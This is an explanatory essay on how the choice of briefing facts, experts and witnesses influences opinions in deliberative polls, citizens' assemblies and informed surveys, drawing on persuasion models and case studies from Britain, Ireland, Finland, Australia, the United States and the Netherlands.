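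The prosecutor gains because a verdict has only two possible values. If the judge's response rose in exact proportion to her belief, no investigation could change the average response. Designers can therefore partly remedy the problem by asking for probabilities instead of verdicts. If the city asked jurors how likely each incinerator was to be safe, their answers would average about 30% whichever inspection it ordered. But this holds only if the jurors reason correctly and know how the city chose the inspection. It would not help the residents who took Briefing A at face value.

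The prosecutor must also choose the investigation in advance and report whatever it finds. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) notes that he benefits from being able to commit to this. If he could alter the report afterwards, he would declare every defendant guilty, and the judge would ignore him and acquit them all. Most briefers are under no such commitment, because they choose what to include after seeing the evidence.

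*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) describes a case in between. A sender first runs an experiment whose result everyone sees. He may then run more experiments in private and disclose only the outcomes he likes, and the receiver can't tell how many he ran. A government department is in much the same position when it publishes its official evaluation and then quotes from other studies of its own choosing.

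### When rival briefers reveal more

The designer could let someone with opposite aims supply the facts a briefer leaves out, so that readers don't have to guess them. Suppose the town lets a supporter of the closure choose two facts and an opponent choose the other two. The supporter picks +3 and +2 and the opponent picks −3 and −2. The total is zero and support is 50%, as it would be if residents had read all six facts. This result doesn't require fair advocates or suspicious residents. Milgrom and Roberts similarly conclude that competition between parties with sufficiently opposed interests can reduce or even remove the decision-maker's need for prior knowledge and sophistication. Some polls and assemblies give opposing advocates a role for this reason, and AI researchers have proposed having two models argue opposite sides before a judge.

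Competition also stops the prosecutor from steering the judge, provided that the defence can order any test it likes. While the judge is unsure about a defendant, the lawyer who is about to lose can gain by ordering another test that might change her mind. The lawyers therefore have reason to keep ordering tests until she knows who is guilty, and she then convicts 30 people instead of 60. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, study the general case, in which every sender can choose any signal, and find that more competition tends to reveal more information.

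Real briefers are limited in what they can reveal, which makes competition between them less reliable. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, find that competition's effect on how much people learn is ambiguous in general and depends on which signals each sender has available. For example, one agency might hold a table of test results listed under code numbers while another holds the key to the codes. If both wanted readers to learn the results, they would publish the table and key together, but when they act separately, each may see no point in publishing its half, which means nothing without the other.

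Opposing camps may also want to hide the same fact. If a cheap bus lane would solve most of the town's traffic problem, people who want to close the street and people who want to leave it alone might both prefer not to mention it. Letting each camp choose half the briefing would then leave the bus lane out.

The result is more encouraging when rivals each promote their own proposal. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models several senders who compete for one receiver by disclosing how good their proposals are. Each sender discloses more as the number of senders grows, but full disclosure arises only in the limit of infinitely many senders. An assembly that hears from three rival developers should therefore expect to learn more than it would from one, but not everything.

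*Competition in Persuasion An Experiment* (2021) found much the same in a laboratory. Two senders together revealed more information than one did, so receivers earned more, but the senders did not reveal everything.

Even with two capable and completely opposed advocates, somebody has to decide how much space each one gets. In the town, equal space worked because the two sides had matching sets of weights. When the weights don't match, a short briefing favours the side whose case rests on one strong point. Suppose the three facts in favour weigh +4, +1 and +1 and the three against weigh −2 each, so the full set still adds up to zero. If each advocate may present one fact, the total is +2 and support is 70%. With two facts each, the total is +1 and support is 60%. With all three, support returns to 50%.

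*Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) models this choice. An institution divides readers' exposure between two opposed advocates, who then choose which true evidence to show, and the division affects what they choose. The model's readers average whatever they see. The paper acknowledges that this assumes no suspicion at all, while the experiments support only the weaker claim that readers are not suspicious enough. More suspicious readers might allow for the +4 advocate's advantage, but they would first have to know that the other side had two more facts to present.

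## How far briefings and experts move opinions

Economic models show that a careful choice of true facts can change a result. Most studies of real juries, polls and assemblies instead measure how far people's opinions move after they receive whatever information the organisers prepared. In the town, such a study would measure the effect of Briefing A but not briefing sensitivity, because no similar group would have read Briefing B.

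### What changed in Manchester

Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell (2002), in *Considered Opinions*, compared the 301 participants' answers to 52 questions before and after the 1994 Manchester poll on crime. The average answer changed by a statistically significant amount on 35 of the questions. On a five-point scale, average support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19, and support for the right to silence under police questioning rose from 2.81 to 3.19.

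Averages hide some of the changes in individual answers. Average support for the death penalty barely changed, from 3.80 to 3.79, yet 42% of participants gave a different answer the second time. Some of these changes are probably noise, because people with weak opinions often answer the same question differently on another day.

Participants also learned a good deal. The share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50% to 80%. The share who knew that it had more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined rose from 20% to 58%. Luskin and colleagues think these facts made people who had wanted more and harsher imprisonment hesitate, because crime was rising even with so many people in prison.

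On four of five sets of policy questions, participants who answered all seven quiz questions correctly at the end moved 7 to 10% of the scale further in the direction of the overall shift than those who answered none correctly. Pressure from other members of the small groups seems to have mattered less. If people had simply been conforming to their group, most groups would have become more extreme, but only about half did. Being in the group with the highest starting average rather than the lowest shifted a participant by about 4% of the scale.

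This is decent evidence that learning changed opinions, although people who knew more at the end of the weekend may also have listened harder or cared more. The Manchester poll had no control group. A later American poll had two, and most of the significant changes still held when compared with them. The effects may also last. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects* reports that participants in one deliberative poll still voted differently from a control group about a year later.

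These results don't show how sensitive opinions were to the choice of facts in the briefing, because everyone got the same briefing. Both facts that participants learned about prison gave them reason to doubt that more prison is the answer. If the organisers had instead stressed how many burglaries a persistent offender commits in a year outside prison, participants' opinions might have moved less, or in the opposite direction.

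### Whether information or discussion does the work

If people change their minds mainly by talking to each other, the briefer has less power, because participants bring many of the arguments themselves. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions* notes that researchers disagree about this. The Manchester data can't resolve the disagreement, because the reading, group discussions and expert panels all took place between two consecutive questionnaires.

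*Deliberation in the Wilderness* reports on a much smaller exercise in Australia, in which twelve randomly selected citizens of Far North Queensland spent four days considering the future of the Bloomfield Track, a controversial road near Cape Tribulation. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) found that participants' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion. They attribute much of the change to "deliberation within", meaning that participants thought the matter through privately as they took in the evidence.

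Twelve people is a tiny sample. The order also matters, because jurors normally hear the evidence first, which leaves less for the discussion to change. A jury that talked for two days before seeing any evidence might have shown the opposite pattern.

Setälä, Grönlund and Herne (2010) studied Finnish citizens deliberating about nuclear power. In *Evidence in Deliberative Mini-Publics*, Curato, Farrell and colleagues (2023) cite this work as showing that briefing materials and contact with experts help to explain much of what participants learn. But a juror can learn how a reactor works without changing her view on whether to build one.

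The best experiment on the question took place in New Haven, Connecticut, in March 2002. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) studied 132 participants in a deliberative poll on whether to expand the regional airport and whether local towns should share the property-tax revenue from new businesses. The organisers sent everyone briefing material on both issues in advance. On Saturday morning, half of the small groups, chosen at random, discussed tax sharing and questioned experts about it, while the other half did the same for the airport. All participants then answered the questionnaire before the groups swapped topics.

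By then both halves had received the same documents and spent the same weeks at home. They differed only in which issue they had just deliberated.

| Change from first interview to end of first session | Groups that deliberated tax sharing | Groups that deliberated the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Support for voluntary or state-encouraged tax sharing over local control (scale from −1 to +1) | +0.313 | −0.012 |
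| Correct answers about tax sharing | 24% to 64% | 27% to 34% |
| Support for expanding airport service over ending it (scale from −1 to +1) | −0.085 | −0.168 |
| Correct answers about the airport | 38% to 46% | 40% to 56% |

The posted material alone barely changed opinions on tax sharing. The groups that deliberated the airport first had also received the material, but their opinions on tax sharing did not change until they deliberated that issue in the afternoon. By the end of the weekend, the participants as a whole had shifted from preferring local control (−0.115) to preferring some form of non-compulsory sharing (+0.241).

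On the airport, the gap between the two halves was small enough to be due to chance, and most of the movement seems to have happened before the weekend. Farrar and colleagues suggest that people already had firmer views on it. In the year before the poll, the main local newspaper ran 74 articles about the airport and mentioned tax sharing seven times. If this explanation is right, organisers have the most influence on obscure issues, where participants get nearly everything they know from the exercise.

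The experiment separates the effect of the weekend from that of the weeks at home, but each session combined small-group discussions with expert panels, so the effects of information and discussion can't be told apart. The briefing document may even have influenced opinions through the discussions, since moderators bring its arguments into every group, and a participant who never opened it could still have heard its contents on Saturday morning.

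Experiments of this kind are rare. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* cites only two studies that test the parts of a deliberative poll separately, this one and one by Sandefur and colleagues in 2022.

### How much influence experts have

The Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016–2018 brought 99 citizens together over several weekends to discuss issues including abortion, ageing, climate change and the conduct of referendums. *Reactions to experts in deliberative democracy* (Müller, Kennedy and Maher, 2023) analyses transcripts of its public sessions, which run to more than 380,000 words and cover 64 expert talks and 24 question-and-answer sessions. It uses a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together, to estimate how much of each talk and of the later questioning concerned a given subject, such as pensions.

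When an expert spoke almost entirely about one topic, the model predicted that the topic would take up about half of a question session that followed. Welcome speeches and voting procedures had no such effect. Members drew up their questions in private table discussions, so the questions give some idea of what they discussed there.

We would expect people to ask experts about what the experts had just told them. The organisers also limited some question sessions to particular topics, which could produce part of the correlation even if the talks had no influence. Still, an assembly that never hears about a topic will probably spend less time on it, so whoever draws up the programme has some control over the agenda. The study can't show which way members' opinions went, since a talk about the cost of pensions could provoke an hour of objections.

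Müller and colleagues found that questions followed the topics of women's talks less closely than those of men's. If the effect is real, replacing one speaker with another who gives the same talk could change what an assembly discusses. However, the result rests on only 23 talks by women, and they could not determine the reason for it. They found no conclusive difference between academics and other speakers.

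A 2020 study by Muradova, Walker and Colli found that proposals repeated by several experts were more likely to end up among the members' recommendations. The repetition may not have caused this, since experts may repeat a proposal because it is good and members may adopt it for the same reason.

Testing whether the choice of experts affects opinions requires changing the experts while keeping the question the same. A Finnish team did this in March 2021 with 70 people, who met online for about four hours a day over two days to discuss restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. On Saturday, half of them questioned a professor of public law and a sociologist, while the other half questioned two health experts. On Sunday, the groups swapped experts. The team expected the health experts to raise support for restrictions, the law professor and sociologist to lower it, and whichever pair a group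 heard first to have the stronger effect.

By Saturday evening, the two halves had heard well-qualified people with different emphases, so that evening's questionnaire is a small test of briefing sensitivity. Participants who had heard the health experts had become more likely to prefer binding restrictions to recommendations. That shift reversed on Sunday, after they heard the lawyer and the sociologist. Two other statements showed no significant change. On a 50-point index of support for specific restrictions, the half that had heard the lawyer and the sociologist rose by 0.66 points more than the other half. The team had predicted the opposite, but chance could easily explain the difference. By Sunday evening, the order of the experts had no detectable effect.

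This is only partly reassuring. With 35 people in each half, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Participants received no written briefing and wrote the questions themselves, so they had more control over the information than most assembly members do. They had also lived with the restrictions for a year, and the New Haven results suggest that opinions on such a familiar subject would be hard to change, whoever spoke.

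*Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens' Assemblies?* (Newig, 2026) reviews 92 empirical studies and finds substantial evidence that experts influence both the deliberations and the recommendations. Newig doesn't regard this as a fault in itself, which seems right, since there would be little point in inviting experts who had no influence. Experts are influential partly because they know more than the participants, who may defer to them, and partly because they frame the issue and help set the agenda.

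According to Newig, these effects are strongest when time is short, when the subject is highly technical, and when organisers choose the experts from a narrow range or without explaining how. Participants who have plenty of time, competing experts and a neutral facilitator reinterpret what they hear and reach their own judgments. The Finnish exercise was short, but it offered competing experts and let participants direct the questioning, which may be why the experts' influence was hard to detect.

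Calling influence "undue" requires some idea of how much is proper, which studies of expert influence can't provide. An assembly could meet all of Newig's conditions and still not hear a fact that would have changed its vote.

### When people hear competing frames

Survey experiments provide clearer evidence that different defensible descriptions can produce different answers, because researchers assign the wording at random. In a 2004 chapter on issue framing, Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault report that 85% of people favoured allowing a hate group to hold a political rally when the question began by mentioning the importance of free speech, compared with 45% when it began by mentioning the risk of violence. Both considerations are genuine, and an honest briefer could have led with either.

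Sniderman and Theriault argue that this exaggerates the problem, because in real politics people usually hear both sides. When they gave respondents the two competing frames together, respondents tended to choose the position that fitted their existing values. This suggests that a briefing that includes both considerations would help people reach positions consistent with their values, as informed-preference exercises are meant to do.

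In a 2007 article on framing in competitive democracies, Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that hearing both sides helps less when one side's argument is weaker. They had some people rate how persuasive arguments about a hate-group rally and limits on urban growth were, then gave other people different mixtures of the strong and weak ones. Two strong arguments on opposite sides largely offset each other. When people heard a strong argument on one side and a weak one on the other, their opinions usually moved toward the strong argument's side, and repeating the weak one did little to change that.

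Presenting one argument for each side can therefore balance the number of arguments without making the two sides equally persuasive. The evidence here comes from real respondents, whereas the earlier example used invented residents. A "strong" argument here is only one that people found persuasive, so a misleading argument can be stronger than a sound one.

These experiments probably overstate how far briefings and experts would move opinions in an assembly. Respondents read a sentence or a short text and answer soon afterwards, with nobody to point out what it omitted. Assembly members have days to notice such omissions. But an informed survey, which people complete alone in one sitting, is much more like the experiments.

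### Comparing one poll with another

Organisers sometimes repeat an exercise on the same topic, which gives a rough check on how sensitive the results are to the briefing. Beginning in 1996, participants in eight regional deliberative polls in the United States considered how to meet future electricity needs and answered almost identical questionnaires. Each poll had different participants, and the expert panels overlapped only moderately, so the answers they heard from experts varied considerably. Luskin and colleagues report that the results were still broadly the same across the polls.

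The agreement among the eight polls is good evidence that the changes did not depend on a few charming speakers. It is weaker evidence about the briefing as a whole, because electric utilities sponsored all eight polls and all followed the same format. If the organisers left the same fact out every time, all eight results would have shifted in the same direction, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation.

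Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010) looked for a consistent lean of this sort in *Is Deliberation Neutral?*. They collected 65 statements on which participants in deliberative polls in the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark had significantly changed their views, and coded the values that each change favoured. Participants tended to become more cosmopolitan, more egalitarian and more collectivist. The clearest shifts were on statements about how the world is rather than what people should do about it.

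The facts on those issues might support such views. Talking politely with a varied group of strangers about the common good might also encourage them, whatever the briefing contains. Or the people who write briefings might share those values and choose facts accordingly. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Gastil and colleagues also had access only to statements on which opinion had changed, so they could not tell how often it did not change.

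Of the deliberative exercises described here, only the Finnish one gave comparable groups different expert information on the same question and compared their resulting opinions. It found little difference, in a sample of 70. The framing experiments found large differences, but in surveys without deliberation. None of these studies measured how much opinions depend on the briefing in the typical case, where a few dozen people spend several days with a written briefing on an unfamiliar subject.

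### Estimating informed opinion without a briefing

Some political scientists try to estimate what an informed public would want without informing anybody. They want to test the idea that ignorance does little harm because individual mistakes cancel out across a large population. Larry Bartels published an influential version of the method in 1996, applied to votes in US presidential elections, and Scott Althaus applied a similar one to policy opinions in 1998. It works roughly as follows:

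1. A survey records each person's opinion, social background and level of political knowledge.
2. The researcher fits a statistical model that predicts opinion from background and knowledge, and lets knowledge have a different effect in different social groups.
3. The model predicts what each person would think with the highest knowledge score and the same background.
4. The average of these predictions is the simulated informed opinion.

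Well-informed people are socially unusual, so counting only their opinions would not show what the whole public would think if it were informed. For example, a town of 50 homeowners and 50 renters might vote on a property tax cut. Forty of the owners and ten of the renters do well on a knowledge quiz. Among these well-informed people, 70% of the owners and 30% of the renters want the cut, which makes 31 people out of 50, or 62%. The simulation instead applies the informed owners' rate to all 50 owners and the informed renters' rate to all 50 renters, which puts support at 50%.

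Bartels measured knowledge by interviewers' ratings of how well informed each respondent seemed. Across six elections from 1972 to 1992, he estimated that sitting presidents did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. So uninformed voters' mistakes did not entirely cancel out. Althaus measured knowledge by respondents' scores on factual questions, and found that simulated informed opinion differed from actual opinion on many policy issues.

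The method compares different people, and Luskin and colleagues point out that such studies can adjust for only some of the other differences between the well informed and the badly informed. People who follow politics closely may also have different friends, jobs or temperaments, and the estimated effect of knowledge could include the effects of these differences.

Nobody briefs the respondents in this method, but whoever writes the quiz decides what counts as being informed. Suppose 1,000 people say whether they want longer prison sentences, and two facts bear on the question. Knowing how large the prison population already is makes people less favourable, while knowing how many crimes repeat offenders commit makes them more favourable.

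| What people know | Number of people | Support for longer sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 250 | 50% |
| Only the size of the prison population | 250 | 30% |
| Only the crimes of repeat offenders | 250 | 70% |
| Both facts | 250 | 50% |

If the quiz covers only the prison population, the second and fourth groups pass, and their average support is 40%. Assuming that the groups have the same social background, the simulation's estimate is that 40% of an informed public would be in favour. If the quiz covers only repeat offenders, the estimate is 60%, even though the respondents and their opinions are the same. Choosing the quiz question has the same effect here as choosing the fact for a briefing, but it is harder to spot because a quiz looks like a measuring instrument.

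A quiz with many questions is less sensitive to any one of them, but a single question can still change whether the average score rises or falls. The Manchester quiz included four items on general British politics. One was the statement that nobody may be on the electoral register in two places, which is false. Most participants thought it was true, perhaps because nobody may vote twice in the same election. With the official answer, the average score on the four items fell over the weekend from 42.3% to 40.1%. If the researchers had accepted the popular answer as correct, it would have risen from 54.8% to 58.5%. Neither change was statistically significant, and Luskin and colleagues dropped the item as a trick question.

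They also guess that a person with a perfect score on their seven remaining items would know ten per cent, or one per cent, of everything that one could ask. A simulated "fully informed" public is one that would answer every question on a particular quiz correctly, and an equally fair quiz on the same subject could produce a different public.

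## Who writes the briefing in polls and assemblies

Newig's review found that experts influence an assembly most when organisers choose them from a narrow range or without explaining how. An organiser who wants to avoid this must still decide who chooses the experts and writes the documents. She can do both herself, ask a committee to check her work, let opposing advocates approve their own side's case, or let the participants choose. Many exercises mix these arrangements. In all of them, somebody also decides who sits on the committee, who speaks for a side, or who handles the participants' requests.

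### The organiser or sponsor writes it

KFF wrote its own one-sentence briefing on foreign aid, and the sponsors of many short surveys also write their own briefings. This is quick, makes it clear who is responsible for mistakes, and stops pressure groups from bargaining over every paragraph until the briefing is too long to read. But sponsors often hope for a particular answer, and people who disagree with them may not see the draft in time to object.

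In 2007 the British environment department held a Climate Change Citizens' Summit in London to help develop its climate policy. According to *Experts and evidence in deliberation* (Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues, 2020), the 152 participants heard speakers from business, trade unions, a consumer body and academia, who had five minutes each, and a government speaker, who had 20. The government therefore took half the speaking time, and nobody presented an opposing argument.

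Some governments put an independent chair in charge of the assembly instead. In *Reflections from the Chair*, Ni Shuilleabhain (2026) describes how this works in Ireland, where she chaired a citizens' assembly on biodiversity loss in 2022 and 2023. The government sets the topic, the Taoiseach (the prime minister) nominates the chair, and civil servants on loan from their departments run the office. She argues that this keeps government departments from influencing the assembly, because the parliament that commissions it takes no part in any decisions.

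An independent chair can resist a minister who objects to a speaker halfway through an assembly. This offers less protection if the prime minister nominates a chair who is likely to choose speakers the prime minister favours. The assembly on biodiversity streamed its sessions live, so anyone could check what members heard, but the streams did not show which speakers the organisers had considered and rejected.

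People are quicker to suspect a ministry whose own position is well known. When Austria's climate ministry, under a Green Party minister, prepared a climate assembly, the Equality by Lot blog post *Austria's Climate Citizen Council* (2022) raised suspicions about the choice of organiser and scientific experts. Such suspicions do not show that a briefing was slanted, but a ministry that hosts the event will find them hard to dispel.

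### The British nuclear consultation

A dispute in Britain shows how hard it is to correct a sponsor's briefing afterwards. In 2006 Tony Blair's government consulted the public on energy policy and then backed new nuclear power stations. Greenpeace took the government to court, and in February 2007 the High Court ruled the consultation unfair, partly because the public had received too little information about the costs of nuclear power and the disposal of its waste. The government had to consult again.

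For the second consultation, the government hired Opinion Leader Research, a polling company, to run day-long events around the country in September 2007. About a thousand members of the public received material on nuclear power, discussed it and answered questions. Greenpeace and other environmental groups withdrew from the consultation shortly before the events, arguing that the government had already made up its mind.

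Greenpeace then complained about the material to the Market Research Standards Board, which enforces the professional code of Britain's Market Research Society. The board upheld the complaint in October 2008, finding that some of the information was inaccurate, misleading or unbalanced, which created a material risk of leading people towards a particular answer. The ruling could make little difference by then, because the government had announced in January 2008 that it would let energy companies build new nuclear power stations.

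The board found a risk of steering but did not measure whether the material had changed anyone's answer. Because the society's code applies to market researchers, the board could judge the research company but not the ministry that had commissioned the work.

By withdrawing, the environmental groups kept their names off an exercise they distrusted, but they also gave up whatever chance they had to correct the material before a thousand people saw it.

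### An advisory committee checks it

Deliberative polls try to catch such problems earlier. The organisers draft a briefing document and show it to an advisory group of people with different views, who ask for corrections and additions. Meta has also used an advisory committee in its public forums on AI.

A committee is good at catching false statements, and omissions that would embarrass one side. If the town's briefing on closing its main street left out the weak bridge, an adviser representing delivery drivers would probably notice. The sponsor has reason to listen, since an adviser who resigns in protest can discredit the event.

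*America in One Room: Climate and Energy*, a national deliberative poll held online in 2021, used this method. Its participants discussed 72 proposals in 104 small groups. At a webinar about the results, audience members repeatedly asked how the organisers had prevented bias. In its published answers, Stanford said that experts with different points of view had vetted the briefing and that the speakers at the full sessions included representatives of the oil and gas industry.

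The organisers then pointed to the participants' evaluations, and one answer called these "the proof". About 83% of participants said the briefing materials had helped clarify their positions, including 88% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans. The figure for the expert sessions was 77%, with a wider gap between Democrats (87%) and Republicans (67%).

These ratings are useful, because a party that saw a briefing as propaganda would probably have rated it badly. But they can't reveal an omission that participants never noticed. A resident who read Briefing A, which left out the shops' lost trade, could honestly say that it had clarified her position. The organisers also asked whether the materials were balanced, which is a better question, but she might well have answered yes to that too.

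Two of the other answers left the matter open. One person asked how the organisers had chosen the experts, and learned that the experts came from diverse sectors and that participants had rated their sessions favourably. Another asked how to make sure that such a survey was not a "push poll", designed to bias the people who take it. The organisers replied that they had worked hard to get a representative sample, but a representative sample can still receive a slanted briefing.

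A committee that vets documents may also have little say over what people deliberate about. One webinar guest asked whether participants had considered how much more they would pay to reach net zero emissions. The organisers answered that the survey asked about this, but that participants' answers had hardly changed because they had not deliberated about it. If participants had discussed the question, their opinions on it might have changed as much as their opinions on other proposals did. The choice of discussion topics therefore affects which opinions a poll reports as changed.

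### Who appoints the committee

The organisers usually invite the advisers, often in consultation with the sponsor. They can pick people who disagree about the policy and still end up with a narrow committee. Suppose a mayor appoints three people who want to close the main street and three who want to keep it open. All six own their homes, so they might all overlook the possibility that closing the street would make the area more attractive and raise rents. A tenant on the committee would probably have raised this.

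The mayor could ask opposing groups to nominate their own advisers, so that he no longer chooses them. He would still have to decide which groups to ask, and he would miss any that nobody had thought of, such as a tenants' association.

Even a varied committee has trouble with a premise the sponsor has already fixed. On 26 June 2010 AmericaSpeaks, a non-profit that ran large public meetings, brought together about 3,500 people across the United States to discuss the federal budget. It asked them to choose tax rises and spending cuts from a list until they had reduced the deficit expected in 2025 by $1.2 trillion. An advisory committee with members from the left and the right had reviewed the materials.

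The Peter G. Peterson Foundation was one of the main funders. Its founder, a billionaire investor, had campaigned for years to reduce the national debt, partly by slowing the growth of Social Security, the public pension system, and Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people. Left-wing critics, including the economist Dean Baker, attacked the funding and the materials. They objected that the exercise treated the deficit as the urgent problem while more than 9% of the workforce was unemployed, and that it steered people towards cutting benefits rather than lowering health care costs overall.

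The participants did not reach the conclusion these critics feared. According to AmericaSpeaks' report, 85% wanted to cut defence spending by at least 5%, and majorities supported higher taxes on companies and on people with very high incomes. More people wanted to keep Social Security solvent by raising high earners' contributions than by raising the retirement age, though about half accepted a higher age.

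A funder with a strong view does not always get the answer its critics expect. Participants had their own opinions about the rich and the army, and the list of options let them express these. The materials may still have had an effect, because nobody knows what the same people would have chosen after reading a briefing by Baker. Participants who thought the government should borrow more until unemployment fell also could not choose that, because the list contained only ways to reduce the deficit.

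### Each side approves its own case

Before running an informed survey, the Program for Public Consultation shows the text to supporters and opponents of the proposal. They check that the briefing is accurate and balanced, and that the arguments for their side are the strongest available.

Having each side vet its own arguments prevents a designer from presenting a weak version of a case she dislikes. The general arguments in the foreign aid survey each convinced a majority, which would have been unlikely if half of them had been weak. The designer also doesn't have to judge which arguments are strong, because each side has a good reason to judge its own carefully.

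The designer still decides how many sides there are. Suppose the town gives advocates 40 minutes to address its jury. Some people want to close the main street all week, some want to close it only at weekends, some want a bus lane, and some want no change. If the designer counts two sides, for and against closing the street, each gets 20 minutes. If she counts four proposals, each gets ten, so the three that restrict cars get 30 of the 40 minutes. She could defend either division as equal treatment.

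The same difficulty arises with foreign aid. Someone who wants to spend the same amount but give it directly to poor families instead of American contractors is neither simply for aid nor against it. The people who receive aid also have a large stake in the decision, but a survey that divides Americans into supporters and opponents has no obvious way to include them.

Advocates who are asked to approve a briefing can refuse. A group that expects to lose may gain more by denouncing the briefing than by improving it. If the designer then finds a more cooperative person to speak for that side, the designer has chosen the side's advocate.

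### What happened when organisers looked for witnesses

Roberts and colleagues studied an attempt to balance two sides in three citizens' juries on onshore wind farms. Researchers held the juries in Coldstream, Helensburgh and Aberfeldy, Scotland, in the autumn and winter of 2013–14, with 47 members in total. On the first of two Saturdays, each jury questioned two witnesses who supported wind farms, two who opposed them, and a "neutral" witness who explained the background. A stewarding board picked the candidate witnesses, and the organisers then had to persuade them to come.

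The organisers approached 25 people to get seven witnesses. Two thirds of the candidates declined because they had other commitments, and half of those mentioned their families or people they cared for. The organisers invited several women, but none could attend, so all seven witnesses were men. One of the seven was a member of the stewarding board, because the organisers could find nobody else.

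The organisers covered the witnesses' travel costs but did not pay them for their time, so the jurors' information depended partly on who was free on a Saturday. All the witnesses who spoke for wind farms worked for a renewable energy company or a trade body. People with a professional interest can probably find the time more easily than a volunteer or a parent of small children, and requiring two witnesses per side does not correct this.

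The neutral witness caused a different problem. Jurors found his introduction to the subject helpful, but some jurors and other witnesses thought he was biased. One complaint was that nobody was there to cross-examine him, whereas a supporter of wind farms faced an opponent who could challenge the supporter's figures.

The advocates did not check each other very reliably either. Afterwards they told interviewers that their own evidence was sound and that their opponents' was inaccurate or misleading. The organisers had asked them all to send their slides in advance, but none did. Roberts and colleagues report that jurors sometimes heard poor evidence or unsupported claims. But the jurors questioned witnesses harder than several of the witnesses had expected, and focused more on facts than on their own emotional reactions.

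All the witnesses disliked the division into "pro" and "con", and most thought it too simple for an issue with more than two sides. The board also chose no witnesses to speak from personal experience, although Aberfeldy already had a wind farm nearby. At least half the witnesses thought the jurors should have heard from ordinary residents. Others considered residents unqualified, which suggests that experts who disagree about wind farms may agree on excluding residents.

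Outsiders often can't find out how organisers made such choices. Roberts, Salamon and colleagues (2022), in *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics*, examined the public reports of 23 climate assemblies, panels and juries held in the United Kingdom since 2019. The number of expert witnesses ranged from fewer than ten to more than a hundred. Every report gave some demographic information about the citizens but none about the experts. None contained a detailed account of how the organisers found and selected the experts, or of how the people who oversaw them were selected.

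Some of these organisers may have followed a careful procedure without describing it, but readers of their reports cannot tell whether they did or just invited people they knew.

### Participants choose

In their study of the wind-farm juries, Roberts and colleagues rank ways of selecting witnesses by how much say the participants have. The least desirable, in their view, is for the commissioning body to recommend the witnesses, and the most desirable is for the participants to name the people they want to hear. Several Australian juries tried a method between these two.

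| Exercise | Who narrowed the choice | What participants decided |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales Energy Enquiry, 2012 | Organisers chose the first day's witnesses, guided by participants' online discussions | The second day's witnesses |
| Infrastructure Victoria, 2016 | An oversight panel chose the first day's witnesses | All later witnesses |
| South Australia, first nuclear jury, 2016 | The list held 85 people who had sent submissions to a royal commission | Which people on the list to hear |
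| South Australia, second nuclear jury, 2016 | A group of interested organisations suggested 160 names | 40 further names, and which of the 200 people to hear |

Letting jury members choose the witnesses makes it harder for a sponsor to keep out an inconvenient expert. The South Australian juries considered the state's role in the nuclear industry after a royal commission recommended that the state pursue a storage site for other countries' nuclear waste. The second jury's members chose the witnesses, and in the jury's report two thirds of the roughly 350 members rejected the plan under any circumstances.

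Participants have trouble choosing witnesses well at the beginning, when they know least. Roberts and colleagues note that people new to a subject may not know what they need to learn, and may pick witnesses who support what they already think. Organisers therefore often choose the first witnesses, who then influence which questions seem worth asking later.

Even when jurors choose the witnesses, the organisers also influence the selection by designing the vote. Suppose 100 jurors each vote for five witnesses, and 60 of them choose the same five supporters of nuclear power. Those five each get at least 60 votes and nobody else can get more than 40, so the jury hears only supporters. If each group of 20 like-minded jurors could name one witness instead, the jury would hear three supporters and two opponents.

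### The Dutch climate assembly of 2025

The Netherlands gave members of its first national citizens' assembly on climate unusual control over their briefing. According to Jacobs, Sipma and Praprotnik, in *The Experts the People Want*, members decided "as much as possible" which information they received and which experts and interested parties they invited.

Other people had made several decisions before the members met. The cabinet and parliament had settled the question: how the Dutch could eat, use things and travel in a way that is better for the climate. In *Vragen van het lid Eerdmans (JA21)* (Eerdmans and Hermans, 2025), a written exchange between a member of parliament and the climate minister, the minister explains that the cabinet proposed the wording and parliament discussed it. The question presupposes that people should change how they live for the sake of the climate, and leaves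 open only how they should do it. A member who doubted this could call a sceptical expert, but the expert's main point would not answer the question.

*Eindverslag van de rapporteurs Nationaal Burgerberaad Klimaat* (De Groot and Koekkoek, 2025), the final report by two members of parliament who followed the process, records that the cabinet nominated the assembly's independent chair and an existing consultation body supplied the staff. The organisers wrote to 70,000 people, and about 4,000 volunteered. They picked 175 of the volunteers by a lottery weighted by age, sex, region, education and opinion on climate policy, so the members were not all enthusiasts for climate policy. The assembly met seven times between January and September 2025.

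The chair of the Dutch national climate citizens' assembly provided scientific findings, explanations of current policy and the views of businesses, campaign groups and professions such as farming. Members could then ask for more information or invite people with other perspectives. EP Groningen's *Values rise to the top in Dutch national climate citizens' assembly* mentions that the assembly also had a scientific board. Much of the members' power therefore lay in adding to an existing programme.

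The interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties) commissioned researchers from three Dutch institutions to evaluate the assembly, and its *Reflectie op instrument burgerberaad* summarises their findings. The researchers found that reliable and varied information was hard to organise on such a divisive subject, but that the organisers had managed to provide enough of it. Members had a relatively large say over what they read and whom they consulted, and nearly all felt that the crucial parts of the process were their own. The question turned out to be too broad, which made it harder to involve the right experts.

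*Het Nationaal Burgerberaad Klimaat*, an openly partisan opinion article published in Wynia's Week in May 2025, opposes the assembly. It alleges that officials rejected or discouraged some of the experts whom members proposed, and used fact checks to undermine the credibility of critical experts. The evaluation is much more favourable. But members could feel in control even if officials had turned away a few experts, because most members would never have heard those experts speak.

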